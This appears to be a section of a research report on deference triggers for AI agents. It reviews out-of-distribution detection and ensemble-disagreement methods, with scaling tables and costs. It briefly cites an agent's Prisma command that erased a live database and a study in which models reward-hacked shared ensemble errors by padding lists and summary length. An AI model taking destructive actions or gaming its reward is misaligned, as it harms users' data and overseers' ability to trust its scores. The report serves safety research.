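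Two studies in 2023 tested whether frozen models, which keep their pretrained weights, could detect unfamiliar inputs. In *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) used RoBERTa, a language model with about 125 million parameters, and took newsgroup posts as the familiar texts. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 1.000 for six of seven unrelated datasets. When they split one collection of news items into familiar and unfamiliar categories, the AUROC was only 0.550. Ordinary fine-tuning on the familiar categories raised that to 0.877, but fine-tuning made far-OOD detection worse, lowering the AUROC on one of the unrelated datasets from 1.000 to 0.945.

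Uppaal and colleagues explain the trade-off by where texts lie in feature space. A frozen model groups texts from the same source into one cluster, so texts from a new source stand out, but a new category within a familiar source does not. Fine-tuning splits that cluster into one per class, and texts from other sources can fall between them.

*How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) reports similar tests on frozen LLaMA models with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. The near-OOD tests used requests to a virtual assistant about banking or travel and treated half of the request types as unfamiliar. The table gives AUROCs for the Mahalanobis distance.

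| Model | Film reviews and unrelated text (far) | Banking requests (near) | Travel requests (near) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 0.991 | 0.896 | 0.895 |
| LLaMA-13B | 0.992 | 0.905 | 0.942 |
| LLaMA-30B | 0.994 | 0.895 | 0.926 |
| LLaMA-65B | 0.991 | 0.951 | 0.959 |

Far-OOD detection was nearly perfect at every size. Near-OOD detection was clearly best at 65 billion parameters, but it didn't improve steadily as models grew to that size, so the evidence that scale helps comes largely from one model. Fine-tuning the smallest model on the familiar banking requests raised its AUROC to 0.958, slightly above that of the frozen model nine times its size.

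The maximum softmax probability did much worse on the same frozen models. On the film-review test, its AUROC was 0.905 at 7 billion parameters and 0.776 at 65 billion. Liu and colleagues computed it from the probabilities of the first token of each class name, but a model not trained on the task often doesn't produce class names at all.

### Frozen models in 2026

*Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) provides the most systematic recent evidence. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil tested 59 pairings of a frozen model with a detection task, 51 in vision and 8 in language, without using labels. For language models, they averaged the features over all the words of the input and computed the label-free Mahalanobis distance of that average. The vision models in the table are three sizes of DINOv3, which learned from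 images without labels. The language models are Qwen3 with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters.

| Models | Familiar and unfamiliar inputs | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 200 ImageNet classes and SSB-hard | 0.714 | 0.795 | 0.865 |
| DINOv3 | 200 ImageNet classes and NINCO | 0.700 | 0.800 | 0.908 |
| DINOv3 | CIFAR-10 and house numbers | 0.997 | 0.990 | 0.983 |
| Qwen3 | CLINC150 assistant requests, in and out of scope | 0.856 | 0.867 | 0.903 |
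| Qwen3 | Film reviews and unrelated text | 0.939 | 0.934 | 0.951 |

Performance rose steeply with model size on two near-OOD image sets, SSB-hard and NINCO, the clean set that Bitterwolf and colleagues built. It also rose on CLINC150, a set of requests to a virtual assistant. The easy tests left little room for improvement. The score on house numbers fell slightly as the model grew, and on film reviews the much older BERT scored 0.965, higher than the largest Qwen3 model.

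Barkley and colleagues compared the Mahalanobis distance with their own, more elaborate detector, which trains a small extra network on the features of familiar inputs, estimates how densely those features are packed around the new input, and compares the slope of the log-density there with its curvature. The gap between the two detectors' average AUROCs on SSB-hard and NINCO was 0.093 with the smallest DINOv3 model and 0.005 with the largest. On CLINC150, the gap was at most 0.006 at every size of Qwen3. A builder with a strong model can therefore start with the Mahalanobis distance.

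Fine-tuning also seems to matter less than it did. Fort and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.96 with a fine-tuned model on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10. On the same test, the elaborate detector came close, with 0.943, using the largest DINOv3 model without fine-tuning.

Such a detector can run before the model writes anything, because the features are available as soon as the model has processed the request. The elaborate version added about 5 milliseconds for the 4-billion-parameter model. Barkley and colleagues propose using the detector to reject a request or send it to a fallback system. But they tested language models only up to 4 billion parameters, and Liu and colleagues only up to 65 billion, so any conclusion about frontier-scale models is an extrapolation. Neither team tested whether the flagged inputs were the ones the model would get wrong.

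### The case that these scores measure the wrong thing

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) reject the whole approach. The maximum softmax probability measures how unsure a classifier is about which label to assign, and the Mahalanobis distance measures whether the features are unusual. They argue that neither measures whether the input comes from a different distribution, and that refining the scores won't change that. Their criticism is mainly of classifiers trained on a fixed set of classes, so their objections may not all apply to a frozen general-purpose model.

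Their most basic objection is that the features of familiar and unfamiliar inputs can be indistinguishable. They trained a small network to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. That training doesn't reward features that separate dogs from cats, and the features of the two animals overlapped almost completely. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537.

A general-purpose model has learned far more features, which reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. To measure the remaining error, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate familiar from unfamiliar images using the model's features. A real detector wouldn't have the unfamiliar images to train on. They treat the gap between the classifier's AUROC and 1 as irreducible error. For DINOv2 ViT-G/14, a model with about 1.1 billion parameters, this error was still more than 5% on a near-OOD test built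 from ImageNet. "Irreducible" is slightly too strong, since the Mahalanobis distance is not a linear function of the features and could in principle separate inputs that a linear classifier can't. In practice, the best detector they tried always did worse than the linear classifier.

Li and colleagues, like Barkley and colleagues, find that near-OOD detection improves with scale but remains imperfect. Li and colleagues also found that detection improved sharply when the pretraining data included the collection the unfamiliar images came from. A frozen model may therefore be good at recognising inputs outside an agent's task because pretraining covered them. Inputs outside both the task and the pretraining data could be harder to detect, and they may be the ones where help is most needed.

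A second difficulty is that most features are irrelevant to any particular kind of novelty and add noise to the distance. When Li and colleagues kept only the most useful directions in feature space for each test, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 points on average. But they needed the unfamiliar images to find those directions, and the directions that helped with one set of images made detection worse on others. This difficulty applies fully to general-purpose models and accounts for much of the remaining error at ViT-G/14.

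Familiar inputs can also be ambiguous. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, and a classifier may be uncertain which one the label refers to. Scores based on its output had an AUROC of only about 0.6 for separating these familiar photographs from unfamiliar ones. The scores also indicated about as much confidence for pictures of striped textures, which match none of the classes, as for ordinary photographs. These problems affect any score computed from a model's output, especially a language model's, because a sentence usually has many acceptable continuations. They don't apply directly to the Mahalanobis distance, which doesn't use the output.

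Sensitivity to ambiguity makes a score wrong for detecting novelty, but it may be an advantage for triggering deference. A classifier that can't tell which of two objects the label refers to is more likely to be wrong, and a mentor who knows what the label is for could say which one is meant.

Li and colleagues also criticise scores based only on how probable an input is among familiar data. Suppose that half the familiar pictures are dogs, spread evenly over 1,000 breeds, and half are cats, spread evenly over 10. A model that learns the frequency of each breed will treat any given breed of dog as a hundred times less probable than a breed of cat, although both are familiar. They argue for dividing the input's probability among unfamiliar data by its probability among familiar data. Zhang and colleagues estimate this likelihood ratio, using the base model's probability in place of the probability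 among unfamiliar data, so the criticism favours their method over raw probability.

The last objection is that epistemic uncertainty about a model's weights would vanish with unlimited familiar data, even though unfamiliar inputs would still exist. Li and colleagues trained a single linear layer on an image classifier's features to separate airplanes, dogs and trucks. They estimated the uncertainty in that layer's weights with a Laplace approximation, which represents the plausible settings of the weights as a bell curve around the best one. With little data, many settings remain plausible, and averaging over them makes predictions less confident far from the training examples. As they added data, the curve narrowed and the averaged predictions got worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs, until they performed close to the single best setting.

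This is a serious problem for a narrow classifier with a simple last layer. Once the data determine the weights of a linear layer, they also determine its predictions for every possible input, including unfamiliar ones. Larger networks are more flexible, and separately trained copies may still disagree about inputs for which the data don't determine the prediction. The label-free Mahalanobis distance on a frozen model avoids the problem because it involves no uncertainty about weights. Adding familiar examples only makes the estimates of μ and Σ more accurate.

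### From a change of topic to a likely error

A classifier with a fixed list of classes is wrong about every input from a new class. If it can only answer "cat" or "dog", it will mislabel every airplane, so a detector of new classes also detects mistakes. An agent built on a language model has no such list and may handle an unfamiliar request well, so its error rate on unfamiliar steps (e₁ in the previous section) could be anything from 0% to 100%.

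Hendrycks and colleagues found that a change in the source of the text hurt a model's performance on some tasks but not on others. They trained BERT on transcripts of telephone calls to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It was right 81.4% of the time on new telephone transcripts, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversations. Using a perfect detector to send every letter to a mentor would therefore have caught slightly fewer errors per question than sending telephone transcripts chosen at random. Detecting a change of source would have been useful on another task, in which models rated how similar two sentences are. The correlation between RoBERTa's ratings and people's fell from 0.91 on news headlines, the material it was trained on, to 0.76 on sentences from other news text.

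Making a model less confident on unfamiliar inputs can make it worse at handling them. When Li and colleagues trained an image classifier to be unsure about a large set of outside images, it became better at detecting most kinds of unfamiliar object, but its accuracy on altered versions of familiar objects fell by more than 10%. They recommend that developers first decide whether a system should handle a given change or report it.

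False alarms can cancel the benefit of asking about unfamiliar steps, even when those steps are riskier. In the previous section's example, 200 of 10,000 steps are unfamiliar, an error costs 20 and a question costs 2. A perfect alarm reduced the total cost from 7,080 to 6,280. Suppose the detector instead performs as the frozen LLaMA-65B did on banking requests, where the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.951. With the threshold set to let 95% of familiar requests through, it missed 25.5% of the unfamiliar ones. The agent would then ask about 149 unfamiliar steps and 490 familiar ones. If the detector's mistakes are independent of the agent's, the total cost is about 7,170, slightly worse than never asking. Each question about an unfamiliar step saves 4 on average and each question about a familiar one loses 1.4, but there are 49 familiar steps for every unfamiliar one. A threshold that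 flags fewer steps might restore part of the saving.

Errors on familiar steps would remain. In the July 2026 accident, only the database address was wrong, and a score that averages features over every word of a command would probably have been almost the same with the correct address.

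## Measuring disagreement between separately trained models

An ensemble may reveal errors that a novelty score misses. Several models receive the same input, and the trigger measures how much their predictions differ. The models should agree if they have all learned the answer, but their predictions may differ if they haven't, even when the input looks routine. The simplest ensemble uses models with the same architecture and training data that differ only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and often the order of the data.

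### Entropy and disagreement

The mutual information term in the entropy formula from the first section measures the ensemble's disagreement. It equals the entropy of the pooled prediction, which is the average of the members' probabilities, minus the average entropy of the members. Suppose an agent is about to run the Prisma command, and the trigger asks two models whether the address belongs to a disposable database. The table gives entropies in bits.

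| Probability of "yes" from each model | Pooled probability | Pooled entropy | Average member entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 60% | 60% | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0 |
| 95% and 25% | 60% | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| 95% and 95% | 95% | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |

The pooled entropy in both of the first two rows is −0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 log₂ 0.4 = 0.97. As in the coin example, only the disagreement term distinguishes the two rows.

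The first row shows a problem with calling the average member entropy aleatoric. The address isn't random, and the developer could settle the question at once. Both models lack the same fact, so their uncertainty is epistemic even though their disagreement is zero. The third row shows a worse problem, because if the address belongs to the live database, both models are confidently wrong and neither entropy nor disagreement indicates the error.

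### Visible and invisible uncertainty

*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) estimates how much an ensemble misses in this way. It starts from a model's loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that came next. Even a perfect predictor would have some loss, because text is partly unpredictable. This is the irreducible loss, and the rest of a model's loss is reducible. For a calibrated model, the average reducible loss equals its epistemic uncertainty, because it measures how much information about the next token is in the context but not used by the model.

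The members' average reducible loss then splits into two parts:

average reducible loss of the members = spread + reducible loss of the pooled prediction

The spread of an ensemble is its members' average loss minus the loss of their pooled prediction. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call this spread the visible part of the uncertainty and the rest the invisible part. The invisible part includes every error the members share, whether because the training data lacked a fact or because no model of that size and design could represent the pattern.

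They mostly use a geometric pool, which averages the logarithms of the probabilities and rescales the results to add up to 1. For the models at 95% and 25%, "yes" gets √(0.95 × 0.25) = 0.487 and "no" gets √(0.05 × 0.75) = 0.194, which rescale to 72% and 28%. The irreducible loss is zero because the facts determine the answer.

| Right answer | Average loss of the members | Spread (visible) | Loss of the pooled prediction (invisible) |
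|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1.037 bits | 0.554 bits | 0.483 bits |
| No | 2.368 bits | 0.554 bits | 1.814 bits |

The spread is the same in both rows, so a trigger can compute it before anyone knows the answer. The part of the loss that the spread doesn't capture is nearly four times as large if the answer is "no". If both models assign 95% to the wrong answer, the average loss is 4.32 bits, and the spread captures none of it.

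### How spread changes with model size

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured spread in 72 comparisons between public language models, using web text collected in August 2026 to reduce overlap with the training data. In 28 comparisons, the models differed only in their random seed. These models came from Pythia, DataDecide and Delphi, three open model families that include repeated training runs. Another 27 comparisons used reruns or slightly altered training recipes, and 17 used larger changes, such as pairing a Qwen2.5 model with a Qwen3 model of similar size. They also trained their own small models, which predict text one byte at a time.

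The models in the largest pair, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-V3.1, have 671 billion parameters each. But the trends in the table were fitted to models with at most 15 billion parameters, so the last column is a long extrapolation. An exponent of −0.2 means that spread is proportional to model size to the power of −0.2. The brackets show how the projection changes with the assumed irreducible loss.

| Family | Parameters per member | Exponent for spread | Exponent for the invisible part | Projected visible share at 1 trillion parameters |
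|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70 million to 405 million | −0.200 | −0.285 | 19% (12–23%) |
| DataDecide, trained on C4 | 76 million to 1.3 billion | −0.162 | −0.240 | 17% (10–20%) |
| DataDecide, trained on Dolma | 191 million to 1.3 billion | −0.152 | −0.256 | 19% (11–23%) |
| Qwen2.5 with Qwen3 | 0.5 billion to 15 billion | −0.118 | −0.276 | 33% (17–42%) |
| Delphi | 0.4 billion to 9.7 billion | −0.200 | −0.326 | 20% (11–25%) |

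Spread falls slowly with model size, so a model ten times as large still has between 63% and 76% of the spread. The exponents are not exact. Adding two smaller Pythia sizes changes that family's spread exponent from −0.200 to −0.138. But in every family, the invisible part falls faster than the spread.

The effect on the visible share is easiest to follow with the Qwen exponents. Suppose that a model's reducible loss is 100 units, of which 20 are visible and 80 invisible. If the model becomes ten times as large,

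visible: 20 × 10^(−0.118) = 15.2

invisible: 80 × 10^(−0.276) = 42.4

Total epistemic uncertainty falls to 57.6 units. The ensemble's members disagree less than before, but their disagreement now accounts for about 26% of the total, up from 20%, and the rest remains invisible.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues could not tell whether the invisible part or the total reducible loss follows the power law, since both descriptions fit about equally well. The choice hardly matters over a tenfold change, where their exponents for the total loss of single Qwen models would raise a visible share of 20% to between 25% and 27%. It becomes important over much larger changes, because a power law for the total would eventually give an impossible visible share of more than 100%.

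Hard predictions may explain why spread falls so slowly. The researchers sorted positions in the text by how uncertain a separate model was about the next token, then compared the same positions across Pythia sizes. Disagreement fell quickly where the next token was easy to predict and slowly where it was hard, so hard positions made up a growing share of the spread. This is encouraging for a deference trigger, although a token may also be hard to predict because many alternatives are acceptable.

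With three small Qwen pairs, spread on passages from books fell substantially over the first few tokens of context, then changed little up to 32,768 tokens. This removes one concern about using disagreement in long runs, but the text was not an agent's own output and contained no earlier mistakes by the model. Subject matter had a larger effect than context length. Spread could be several times higher on chess games, folk tunes, chemical formulas and formal proofs than on web text, so a threshold set on one kind of material could produce far more questions on another.

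### How much depends on the irreducible loss

Spread requires no estimate of the irreducible loss, but the visible share does, and nobody knows how predictable web text is. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated the irreducible loss by finding the value that best fitted their models' losses, which was 0.317 nats per byte. A nat is a unit like the bit, but based on natural logarithms. They consider values from 0.260 to 0.334 plausible. The upper limit is the lowest loss any model they tested achieved on the same text, since the irreducible loss can't be higher than that.

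As the Delphi models grew from 0.45 billion to 9.7 billion parameters, their average loss fell from 0.665 to 0.446 nats per byte and their spread fell from 0.031 to 0.016. The next table applies two values of the irreducible loss to these measurements to show how much the assumption matters.

| Assumed irreducible loss | Reducible loss, small to large model | Visible share, small to large model |
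|---|---|---|
| 0.334 | 0.331 to 0.113 | 9.3% to 14.4% |
| 0 | 0.665 to 0.446 | 4.6% to 3.6% |

If the irreducible loss is set to the higher value, the reducible loss falls by two-thirds and the spread by about half, so the visible share rises. If it is set to zero, the reducible loss falls by only a third and the share declines, but zero is unrealistic because it would mean that a perfect model could predict every byte of the web. For the public families, the trend reverses only if the irreducible loss is below a threshold of 0.14 to 0.20, depending on the family, and these thresholds are all below the plausible range. The visible share therefore probably rises, but the spread falls whatever the irreducible loss is.

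### Spread as a predictor of error

A rising average share doesn't show that spread is high on the particular inputs where a model is wrong. To test whether it is, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used a stronger model, such as Qwen2.5-72B for the Qwen pairs, as a stand-in for the true probabilities. They defined a model's error at each position as the extra loss it would have if the stronger model's probabilities were correct. They then tried to predict that error from three scores: the ensemble's spread, the entropy of one member, and a linear probe (a small model trained on one member's internal activations).

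The table gives R² for the largest size tested in each family, on 1,280 positions in the text. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no better than always guessing the average, and a negative value means worse than that.

| Models | Spread | Entropy of one member | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 410 million parameters | 0.351 | 0.265 | 0.100 |
| DataDecide, 598 million | 0.273 | 0.127 | −0.083 |
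| Qwen, 14 billion | 0.536 | 0.096 | −1.349 |
| Delphi, 9.7 billion | 0.347 | 0.116 | −1.591 |

Spread was the best predictor in all four families at these sizes. Its lead over entropy makes sense, because entropy is also high wherever several continuations are acceptable. But in the researchers' own byte-level models, which had at most 51 million parameters in this test, entropy was a better predictor than spread at every size.

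The probe's scores are a poor guide to probes in general. The researchers trained it on only 1,152 positions, used another 384 to decide when to stop training, and used one fixed learning rate. The comparison also favours spread because any mistake that the stronger model shares with the ensemble doesn't count as an error. The target was a gap between two sets of next-token probabilities on web text. The experiment didn't measure whether an action is wrong, which an agent's trigger has to predict.

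### Why larger models may disagree less

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, proposes an explanation for the fall in disagreement. Suppose four models give "yes" probabilities of 95%, 25%, 95% and 25%. Their disagreement is 0.42 bits. Now put them into two groups, each containing one model at 95% and one at 25%, and average within each group. Both groups predict 60%, so the disagreement between groups is zero. The total hasn't changed, because

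disagreement among all models = disagreement between groups + average disagreement within groups.

Kirsch proves that the first term on the right goes to zero as the groups grow, because each group's average approaches the same value. In an experiment with 24 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, disagreement between the groups on unfamiliar pictures of house numbers fell sharply as the groups grew from one model to twelve. The AUROC for detecting those pictures fell only modestly, but enough to cancel an ensemble's usual advantage over simpler scores.

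The more speculative part of the argument is that one large network behaves like such a group. A wide layer averages over many internal units, so separately trained wide networks might produce similar outputs even if their parts would disagree. Kirsch calls this implicit ensembling. Using small networks that read handwritten digits, he trained ensembles of ten at each width and compared their disagreement on digits with their disagreement on pictures of clothing. Average disagreement was 0.188 higher on clothing in the narrowest networks and 0.100 higher in networks 128 times as wide. The AUROC for telling clothing from digits nevertheless rose from 0.824 to 0.848, so disagreement separated the two kinds of image slightly better even though the average gap was smaller.

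To look for hidden disagreement, Kirsch selected ten different subsets of one wide network's weights, each of which could still read digits. These subnetworks disagreed almost as much as ten separately trained networks of the same width, as implicit ensembling predicts. He acknowledges that this doesn't prove that averaging caused the original decline. The entropy of the extracted ensemble was also worse at identifying clothing than the entropy of the original network. Results on larger pretrained image models were mixed, and he tested no language models.

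Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that as their language models grew, the models' shared error fell faster than their disagreement. Averaging alone would not produce this result. It reduces disagreement but does not change the shared error, so the share of error visible as disagreement would fall with model size. The most likely reason for the result is that larger models also learn patterns that smaller ones can't represent.

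Disagreement depends on the method used to produce it as well as on model size. In *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2025) fitted power laws to several uncertainty estimates, mostly for image classifiers. In simple statistical models, epistemic uncertainty falls in inverse proportion to the amount of training data. In their networks it usually fell too, but at a rate that varied unpredictably with design choices, and in one setup it rose. They conclude that even large datasets typically leave some epistemic uncertainty.

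Rosso and colleagues found that the effect of model size on estimated uncertainty varied with the method and the type of network. They often used dropout, which creates an ensemble from one network by switching off random units on each pass. With this method, disagreement fell slowly as Vision Transformers grew, with exponents smaller than 0.2 in magnitude. It stayed roughly flat in ResNets, another type of image network, of 12 million to 60 million parameters. When they instead estimated the uncertainty in the ResNets' weights during training, it rose with size. They also fine-tuned Phi-2, a Microsoft language model, and estimated the uncertainty in the small set of weights they had added. This estimate stayed flat however much fine-tuning data they used, probably because pretraining had already determined most of the model's behaviour.

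Ravanbakhsh and colleagues argue that all of these measurements capture only visible uncertainty. A flat or falling curve may therefore reflect the method as much as the model's knowledge.

### Moving a threshold to a larger model

A builder can't tune a threshold on a small model and reuse it on a large one, because absolute disagreement shrinks while its share of the total can grow. On a model whose visible share is 20%, a threshold spread of 0.020 corresponds on average to a reducible loss of 0.100. After the tenfold growth in the Qwen example, the visible share is 26%, and the same spread corresponds to only 0.076.

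The builder could plausibly either raise or lower the threshold. Raising it to about 0.026 would keep the model asking at the same level of reducible loss, while lowering it to about 0.015 would keep the model asking equally often, because spread has fallen by 24%. Neither correction is safe, because both assume that the averages hold for individual inputs and neither converts reducible loss into the probability of a harmful action, which the cost rule needs. The builder has to compare the large model's scores with the outcomes of that model's actions. If only the ranking matters, the score may need less adjustment. In Kirsch's digit experiment, the ranking held after a change that nearly halved the gap in scores.

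Adding members also changes the scale of the disagreement score. When predictions are close together, an ensemble of S independent members shows on average (S − 1)/S of the disagreement that an unlimited number would. This fraction is half for two members and two-thirds for three, so adding a third member raises the average score by a third without any change in what the models have learned.

### The cost of a frontier-scale ensemble

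The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 cost about $490 million in hardware and power. At that price, training three models separately would cost about $1.5 billion. As of July 2026, the most expensive training runs still cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which charts Epoch AI's data.

Adding a model to an ensemble means repeating the final training run but not the research behind it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs for released models. Leading developers could afford to repeat such a run. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Two extra runs as expensive as Grok 4's would have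 cost about a tenth of that.

The larger obstacle is that the same computation could train a better single model. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared a pair of 371-million-parameter models with a single 759-million-parameter model trained on the same data. The pair's pooled prediction had a slightly lower loss (0.559 versus 0.565 nats per byte). But when they instead matched total training computation, using a 598-million-parameter model trained on more data, the pair and the single model practically tied. Most of the ensembles they tested did worse than the larger model.

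Their scaling laws predict that ensembles eventually outperform single models, in which case a developer would get the uncertainty score as a by-product of better predictions. The estimates of the model size at which this happens are too wide for planning. For Pythia models trained on a fixed amount of data, a pair overtakes a single model at between 2.9 trillion and 1,600 trillion parameters per member. For DataDecide models with equal training computation, the range is 20 billion to 750 billion.

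The ensemble also requires extra computation throughout deployment, because every member has to process each proposed action that the trigger scores. Scoring an action with three members of equal size takes about three times as much computation as scoring it with one.

A builder can avoid training new models by pairing models that already exist, as Ravanbakhsh and colleagues did with Qwen and DeepSeek. The builder needs access to both models' output probabilities, and the two vocabularies must match closely enough for those probabilities to be compared. Existing models may also be less independent than they look. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 share their early training, and shared training reduces disagreement.

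## Building a cheap ensemble from one checkpoint

Few builders can train a frontier-scale model even once, but many can take one set of pretrained weights, called a checkpoint, and train several variants of it on a smaller dataset. This costs far less than pretraining each model separately. But the variants may all give the same wrong answer, because they all lack whatever the checkpoint failed to learn.

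### Three ways to make the members

The most resource-intensive option is to fine-tune the whole model several times. The members start from the same weights but differ in the order of their training data, in any new output layer, and sometimes in which examples they see. Each member is a full copy of the model. *LoRA Ensembles for Large Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph, 2023) reports that LLaMA-13B takes up 25 GB, so five fine-tuned copies take up 125 GB.

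Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to some of them. If W₀ is a matrix of pretrained weights, member i uses

Wᵢ = W₀ + BᵢAᵢ,

leaving out a constant scaling factor. Bᵢ is tall and thin, Aᵢ is short and wide, and the dimension they have in common is the rank. If W₀ has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, a rank of 8 means training 80,000 numbers instead of 25 million. Wang and colleagues' adapters for LLaMA-13B take up 30 MB each and load in 0.1 seconds, compared with about 6 seconds for the full model. The extra memory grows roughly with the number of members times the rank, as *Soft Specialists* (2026) notes.

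LoRA saves much less computation than memory. Each adapter changes the features that later layers receive, so every ensemble member still needs its own forward pass, which is one run of the input through the network. Last-layer ensembles avoid this by freezing everything except the output layer and training several versions of that layer, so the network computes its features only once for each input.

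| Method | What the members share | What differs | Memory for five members of LLaMA-13B | Computation to score one action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-model fine-tuning | Starting weights | All weights after training | 125 GB | Five forward passes |
| LoRA | All original weights | Small added matrices | 25.2 GB | Five forward passes |
| Last layer | Everything before the output layer | Output layer | Just over 25 GB | One forward pass and five output layers |

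### Why the members tend to agree

Suppose a checkpoint never learned what Prisma does to a shadow database. If the fine-tuning data doesn't cover Prisma either, none of the five members will know, and all five may approve the command that erases the live tables. Separately pretrained models can share this gap, but they have more chances to differ because they may have learned different things from the same text.

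LoRA members usually all start with the same predictions as the checkpoint, because the matrix B starts at zero, and they move away only as training changes B. When Wang and colleagues kept the members close to the original model, by penalising changes in output or stopping training early, the benefit of an ensemble could disappear.

*Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles* (Balabanov and Linander, 2024) treats the ensemble members as samples from the plausible settings of the weights. Before fine-tuning, these settings are assumed to follow a bell curve centred on the pretrained weights. The narrower the curve, the closer the members stay to the checkpoint. Whatever the curve's width, the ensemble represents what the fine-tuning data leaves undecided, but not the other models that pretraining could have produced.

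### Shared errors in reward models

The most direct evidence comes from reward models, which score text by how much people would like it. Developers use these scores to train other models. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) describes ensembles built from language models with 117 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Gleave and Irving gave each ensemble member a new, randomly initialized output layer, then fine-tuned all of the member's weights on people's choices between two summaries of the same post. To make the members differ more, they used a form of bootstrapping, randomly leaving out half of the comparisons for each member and counting the rest twice.

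Researchers tested whether an ensemble's disagreement pointed to its errors. Human choices are noisy, so they trained one model on the full dataset and treated its probabilities as the truth. They then trained ensembles on part of the data, using labels drawn from those probabilities, and compared each ensemble's disagreement with its actual error. The rank correlation was 0.25 with 3 members and 0.36 with 42, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings. Disagreement explained at most 13% of the variation in error. The ensembles' pooled predictions were still well calibrated, so a builder who checked only calibration would not have noticed that disagreement was a weak guide to error.

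Gleave and Irving also used the ensemble to choose which comparisons people should label next. Choosing the comparisons its members disagreed on most worked no better than choosing at random. They suspected that the shared checkpoint was the cause, but they had no separately pretrained members to test this with.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues made that comparison in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters. The five models differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each model five times, producing 25 reward models for each size and task. The 25 models were about equally accurate on new examples similar to the training data. But when one model picked the best of several responses, models from the same pretraining run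 scored its choice higher than models from other runs did. This gap remained at the largest size.

In one test, the reward models chose among candidate summaries, and a larger reward model compared the choices with ordinary output. It rated the choices higher 85.3% of the time for a single 3-billion-parameter model, 87.3% for an ensemble of five members from one pretraining run, and 90% for five members from different runs. The ensemble from one run therefore achieved less than half of the gain that the ensemble from different runs did. The larger model was trained on the same preference data as the models it evaluated, but separate pretraining also did better on this task under a different evaluator. On a task that rewarded factual accuracy, the two kinds of ensemble did about equally well.

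Separate pretraining didn't remove all of the shared errors. Eisenstein and colleagues trained language models to maximise the average score of a separately pretrained ensemble and found several cases of reward hacking, where a model gets high scores by exploiting scoring errors. A chat assistant wrote about half of its answers as lists, compared with roughly 8% of the answers in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length in one task, and in another they became shorter and left out numbers. All members of the ensemble gave high scores to outputs with these features. The researchers suggest that training led the models to produce text very unlike the preference data, on which every member extrapolated in the same wrong way.

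*RewardUQ* (2026) describes ensembles as the predominant way to estimate uncertainty in reward models, but *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) lists failures shared by every member as a limit of the method. This is a reason not to train an agent against the same ensemble that later decides when the agent should defer, because the agent could learn to propose actions that every member wrongly approves.

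### How much disagreement shared training removes

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured the loss of diversity by splitting training runs at different points. They trained byte-level models of up to 170 million parameters and saved each one at four stages. From each stage they trained a second copy on the same remaining text in a different order, updating all of its weights. They then compared the spread of the two finished models with the spread of a pair trained separately from the start. If f is the fraction of training that the two models share,

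share of spread lost = 0.857 × f^0.445.

| Shared fraction of training | Calculation | Spread lost | Spread remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.857 × 0.359 | 31% | 69% |
| 50% | 0.857 × 0.735 | 63% | 37% |
| 62.5% | 0.857 × 0.811 | 70% | 30% |
| 90% | 0.857 × 0.954 | 82% | 18% |

Sharing only the first tenth of training already removes nearly a third of the spread. The latest split tested was at 62.5% of training, so the last row is an extrapolation.

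The researchers also froze the models at the 62.5% point and trained pairs of LoRA adapters on the remaining text. These pairs had between a quarter and half the spread of the pairs with fully updated weights, so if full updates keep 30% of the original spread, LoRA keeps roughly 8% to 15%. In a direct comparison on other text, LoRA pairs had 9% to 18% of the spread of separately trained pairs, depending on model size and rank. The adapters also used a different learning rate and optimiser settings, so LoRA's restriction to small corrections may not explain the whole difference.

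The formula fails for models fine-tuned from the same frontier checkpoint, which is the case that matters most to a builder. These models share nearly all of their training, so f is close to 1. At exactly 1, the formula leaves 14% of the spread, but the two models would be identical and the true figure would be zero. Fine-tuning also usually introduces a new kind of data, whereas the models in the experiment continued training on the same kind of text. Model size might help, because the spread remaining after the latest split rose from 25% in a model of 2.7 million parameters to 38% in the largest. But the experiment had only one pair of models at each size, and frontier models are thousands of times larger. Based on these results, a substantial loss of spread is likely at frontier scale, but its size can't be estimated.

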